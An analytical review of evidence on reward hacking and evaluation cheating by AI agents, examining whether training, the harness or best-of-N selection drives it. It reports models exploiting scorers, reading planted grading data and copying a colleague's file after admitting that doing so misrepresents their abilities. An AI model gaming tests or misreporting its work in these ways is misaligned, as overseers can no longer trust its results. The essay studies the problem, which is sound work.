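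A harness that kept the best of several attempts would need about 51 attempts per result to raise the exploit rate from 0.7 per cent to 30 per cent. Selection could not have produced the last figure, because it raises the rate by discarding attempts that are not exploits, and every attempt on that task was an exploit.

METR used a kind of selection to find the RE-Bench cases, first inspecting the runs with unusually high scores. If it had stopped there, its figure would have been close to a selected exploit rate. But it then read every run in the three task families where the high scorers had cheated, and this turned up far more cases, since many attempted exploits had failed. The remaining bias makes the figure too low, because in the other families METR would have missed any exploit that did not raise the score.

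HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so METR could not use the high-score method there. Instead, it had a model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two exploits, the monitor found two more, and the high-score method found one more. If the methods miss exploits independently, there were about six, of which the monitor found four. If the monitor missed a similar share on HCAST, the true rate there could be nearer 1 per cent than 0.7, though this estimate rests on only five exploits.

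In one of METR's prompt experiments, o3 often planned to hack before the harness had returned any failure. METR counted how often o3's first output on a task called Optimize LLM Foundry contained a plan to hack, with 20 runs per prompt. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. Neither a retry loop nor selection can be responsible for plans made that early, which leaves the weights and the task as the prompt describes it.

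METR suggests three reasons for the gap between the two task sets. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the scorer easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. RE-Bench's tasks may also be harder, and the scaffolding was different. All three would change the per-attempt rate p, and none involves choosing between attempts.

METR also believes that o3 learned to cheat in training. It argues that o3 gets no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations, so the habit must come from somewhere else, and that the evaluations probably resemble the environments in which developers train their models. The behavior of human testers on the same tasks makes this more plausible. They were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Still, even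 if o3 had the habit before the evaluations, the claim that reinforcement learning caused it is an inference. Testing it would require running two versions of a model with different training in the same harness.

### Selection inside a run

In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety measured overall cheating rates from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Nine of the ten categories do not select a best attempt. The sycophancy category, for example, measures how far an agent's probability estimates move towards the user's view, averaged across 100 replies to each prompt. Extra attempts could inflate only the software engineering figure, because it counts a task as cheating if any recorded attempt cheats.

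In practice this rule cannot explain the high overall rates. The nine agents averaged 22 per cent on software engineering and 61 per cent across the other categories. Leaving out software engineering raises the overall rate for eight of the nine agents, including Grok 4.7, which goes from 78 to 85 per cent.

However, one episode can include many attempts. In most categories the agent can check its work repeatedly, up to 50 times in the arithmetic tasks and without limit in the writing and protein-design tasks. In several categories honest work cannot succeed. The protein checker accepts only six planted sequences, the drawing leaderboard leaves every valid entry in sixth place, and the jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces. The agents therefore fail repeatedly, as in a retry loop with feedback, and one lapse is enough for the whole episode to count as gaming. In one episode,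 Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, then found a colleague's submission, wrote that using it would misrepresent its own abilities, and opened the file in its next command.

Claude Opus 5 cheated in 25 per cent of the protein episodes. If each episode had eight equally tempting moments, that would be about 3.5 per cent per moment. *CheatBench* rates are free of selection between attempts, but they include any effect of repeated failure on the agent.

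In *BAITBENCH*, the agent selects its own changes, keeping only those that raise its public score. Across seven agents and 1,258 runs, the judges classified 57.1 per cent of final submissions as reward hacking. The benchmark's three task families give a rough idea of how much this selection contributed. In two of them, the agent has to write the shortcut into its code, for example by looking up the known answers for the same customer or device. In the third, the coin-flip task, keeping the luckiest of many worthless models is enough.

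The third family had the lowest rate, 16.3 per cent, against 82.5 and 72.5 per cent for the other two. Its rate should have been high if selection were the main cause. It supplied only about a tenth of the flagged submissions, and some of those may have involved reading the labels directly.

A second result seems to give more support to selection as an explanation. *BAITBENCH* compared runs with and without a hack by the same model on the same kind of task, and the run with the hack had more changes marked "keep" about 76 per cent of the time. Keeping many score-raising changes might lead agents towards shortcuts, but the causation could equally run the other way, since an agent that has found a shortcut will see its score rise repeatedly and so keep more changes.

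Half of the runs included an extra rule not to keep a gain that seemed to depend on leaked or duplicated data, which in effect told the agent to select differently. With the rule, the hacking rate fell from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points, a change that was within chance.

The *BAITBENCH* team had earlier tried the original Autoresearch setup, which has the same keep-or-undo rule, with five agents. They saw no clear cheating, even after telling agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results. They did only a few runs because each was expensive, but the results suggest that keeping the best version does not produce much gaming by itself when there is no easy exploit.

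### The same harness with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that start from the same base. DeepSeek-V3 was post-trained mainly on example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. Both did the same data-processing and programming tasks in the same sandbox, with a 15-minute limit and no retries. The tasks contained the kinds of shortcuts common in real evaluations, such as a folder of grading data next to the input files. V3 exploited them in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent.

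On the logarithmic scale, where the effects of attempts and model add, that difference is as large as the effect of going from one attempt to 25. The harness made only one attempt, so selection contributed nothing.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The two models differ in their entire post-training, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. The sample was also small. Each model was scored on 275 cases, made up of 40 task instances of six steps each and 35 chains of linked steps. V3 produced about two exploits and R1-Zero 38. The gap is still large, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The breakdown by task family is less believable, because it gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, while a single exploit in a family's 60 separate steps would be 1.7 per cent.

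In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In each pair, the developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the sales setting, for instance, a model could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

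These increases are much smaller than Thaman's. At low rates, a rise of 170 per cent is about what a harness would produce by allowing three attempts instead of one. The rise was uneven, averaging 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Two of the three coding settings are short loops in which the model gets three tries at a contest problem with one wrong test and sees the expected output after each failure. Part of the change from training may therefore be in how the model responds to failing tests, which a single attempt with no earlier failures would not reveal.

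Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits or only a style of reasoning that leads to them. The earlier model in a pair was sometimes too weak to reach the exploit, so part of the increase in gaming comes from greater ability.

Evidence from the newest models covers more runs but has no matched pairs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules at any point. All five models cheated in some runs. The rate was 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according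 to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, which would make those rates 37, 60 and 67 runs.

AISI found no trend in cheating with capability and concluded that a model's cheating depends on the details of its training, including its alignment training. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because AISI compared different finished models rather than versions of one model. Small differences between models also mean little. METR found a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run in its standard harness, but in AISI's figures GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly below GPT-5.4, with 60 runs against 67.

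On *CheatBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated in five of the eight tasks that Phan and colleagues gave to older models. GPT-5 cheated less than the newer models on average, but its cheating rate was 90 per cent or higher in four of the eight. Cheating rose between generations on this benchmark, but the rise was uneven and the older models were not all honest.

| Report | Runs | Where selection could enter | What counts as one case | Rate |
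|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | All HCAST runs | Nowhere | A run with an attempted exploit | 0.7% |
| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | All runs in three task families, high scorers elsewhere | In choosing which runs to inspect | A run with an attempted exploit | About 30%, and 100% on one task |
| Phan and colleagues | About 10 to 50 episodes per category | In software engineering, where any attempt counts | An episode with a cheating attempt | 11% to 78% |
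| *BAITBENCH* | 1,258 across seven agents | Inside the run, where the agent keeps its best version | A final submission | 21% to 76% |
| Thaman | 275 scored cases per model | Nowhere | A task step or a chain of steps | 0% to 14% |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | 80 problems in each contest setting, 100 runs in the sales setting | In the contest settings, which stop at the first pass within three tries | A run that games its setting | 32% to 170% higher after reinforcement learning |
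| AISI | 475 per model | Nowhere | A run with a cheating attempt | 8% to 14% for three models |

In the last column, the rates from METR, AISI and Phan and colleagues include failed attempts to cheat, whereas *BAITBENCH* counts only shortcuts that end up in the submission. Some of the rates would be lower under the stricter definition, which requires an exploit to raise the score.

### The same model in a different harness

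If training alone explained gaming, a model would game at about the same rate in any harness. Phan and colleagues test this in every category except sycophancy by comparing providers' harnesses with Terminus-2.

| Model | Provider's harness | Terminus-2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% | +55.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 60.3% | +11.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.8% | 91.6% | +9.8 |
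| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | 80.7% | +5.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.4% | 86.9% | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.7% | 49.2% | −2.5 |

A typical category has around 20 episodes, so chance alone could move an average by up to ten points. Most of these changes are therefore unremarkable, but Muse Spark's is not. It had the lowest rate of the six models in Meta's own harness and the highest in Terminus-2. On the writing and drawing tasks, it never cheated in Meta's harness and always did in Terminus-2.

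If Muse Spark's rates on writing and drawing were really zero in the first harness, picking the best of any number of attempts there could not have raised its average across the nine categories above 78 per cent, so selection alone cannot explain the gap between the two harnesses. Something else that differs between them, such as their system prompts or tools, changed how the model behaves within a run.

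A standard decomposition of the variation in these twelve averages attributes 60 per cent to the model, 13 per cent to the harness and 27 per cent to the interaction between them. Most of the interaction comes from Muse Spark. The harness accounts for between 13 and 40 per cent, depending on how much of the interaction is attributed to it. Opposite changes on different tasks also offset each other in the averages. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, but its cheating rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent on mathematics and rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent on board games.

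*BAITBENCH* found a smaller effect when it moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to OpenCode, using 112 and 97 matched pairs of runs respectively. With each combination of task, size and prompt weighted equally, the change was +4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (interval −3.8 to +13.2) and −4.2 points for Sonnet (−11.4 to +3.3). Neither change is significant, but the data are also compatible with a ten-point increase for GPT-5.4.

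The results of *CheatBench* and *BAITBENCH* are easy to reconcile. Without Muse Spark, the average change in *CheatBench* is 5 points, about the size of the changes in *BAITBENCH*. Most swaps between established harnesses seem to matter little, but an occasional one has a very large effect. It is hard to predict which swaps will have one, and testing two models is not enough to find out. In *ImpossibleBench* too, most models cheated more in the scaffold with more tools.

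Changes to the task environment have a more consistent effect. Thaman ran the benchmark again with stricter output checks, protected grading files and less access to files outside the task. The average exploit rate across the models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed. The same models also exploited more when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks but reached 1.8 and 1.2 per cent on versions with more data and tighter limits. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the exploit rate did not fall for any of the 13 models.

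The disagreement over whether gaming is learned or caused by the harness is therefore partly about wording. METR's claim that training taught o3 to cheat and the finding that Muse Spark cheats at more than twice the rate in another harness can both be true, because a learned habit may show up more in some harnesses than in others. But since the rate can change with the harness, a rate measured in one harness can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

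### The case for selection

Selection may still matter in practice, because almost none of these evaluators selected among runs. They wanted to know how a model behaves, so they ran it and counted how often it gamed the task. A company that wants working software has good reason to run the agent again, and the published single-run rates are a poor guide to how often the result it keeps will be gamed.

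Retries can make cheating common even in models that rarely cheat on a single run. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap reflects the models alone only if both ran in the same harness. If every task had the 0.8 per cent rate and the harness always selected an exploit when one occurred, ten attempts would deliver an exploit 7.7 per cent of the time and a hundred attempts 55 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview's rate on AISI's tasks was 7.8 per cent per run, so under the same assumptions ten attempts would reach 56 per cent.

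Those figures are upper limits, because some of the runs they are based on contain only a failed attempt to cheat, which would not make a harness more likely to keep the run. They would also be lower if exploits were concentrated on a few tasks, as o3's were on RE-Bench, or only matched the scores of honest solutions.

The protein task in *CheatBench* is close to the worst case for selection, since its checker accepts only the planted sequences. Claude Opus 5.5, which has the lowest overall cheating rate on the benchmark, looked at the colleague's file in 20 per cent of protein episodes. If each of those runs had submitted a copied sequence, a harness that made ten attempts and kept an accepted one would have delivered a copy 89 per cent of the time. A customer who saw only the delivered sequences would greatly overestimate how often individual runs cheat.

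*CheatBench* and *BAITBENCH* both compared harnesses that run the agent once rather than choosing between finished attempts, so their harness swaps do not count against a selection effect. Their results do limit how large the context effect and the effects of different tools and prompts could be. *SpecBench* did compare ways of selecting, but its visible scores gave little basis for choosing between attempts. Nobody seems to have run ten attempts per task on a benchmark with planted exploits and applied a best-of-ten rule to the log, although this would only require repeating *CheatBench*'s existing episodes.

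Until someone measures the selection effect in real loops, estimates of its size rest mostly on arithmetic, and they depend heavily on the model. Grok 4.7 cheats in 78 per cent of runs on average in *CheatBench*, so selection can add at most 22 percentage points, however many attempts the harness makes. For an agent that cheats in 1 per cent of runs, selection can add up to 99 points. Training that lowers the per-attempt rate without eliminating the behaviour will therefore increase the share of the remaining gaming that comes from selection, at least among people who run their agents in long loops.
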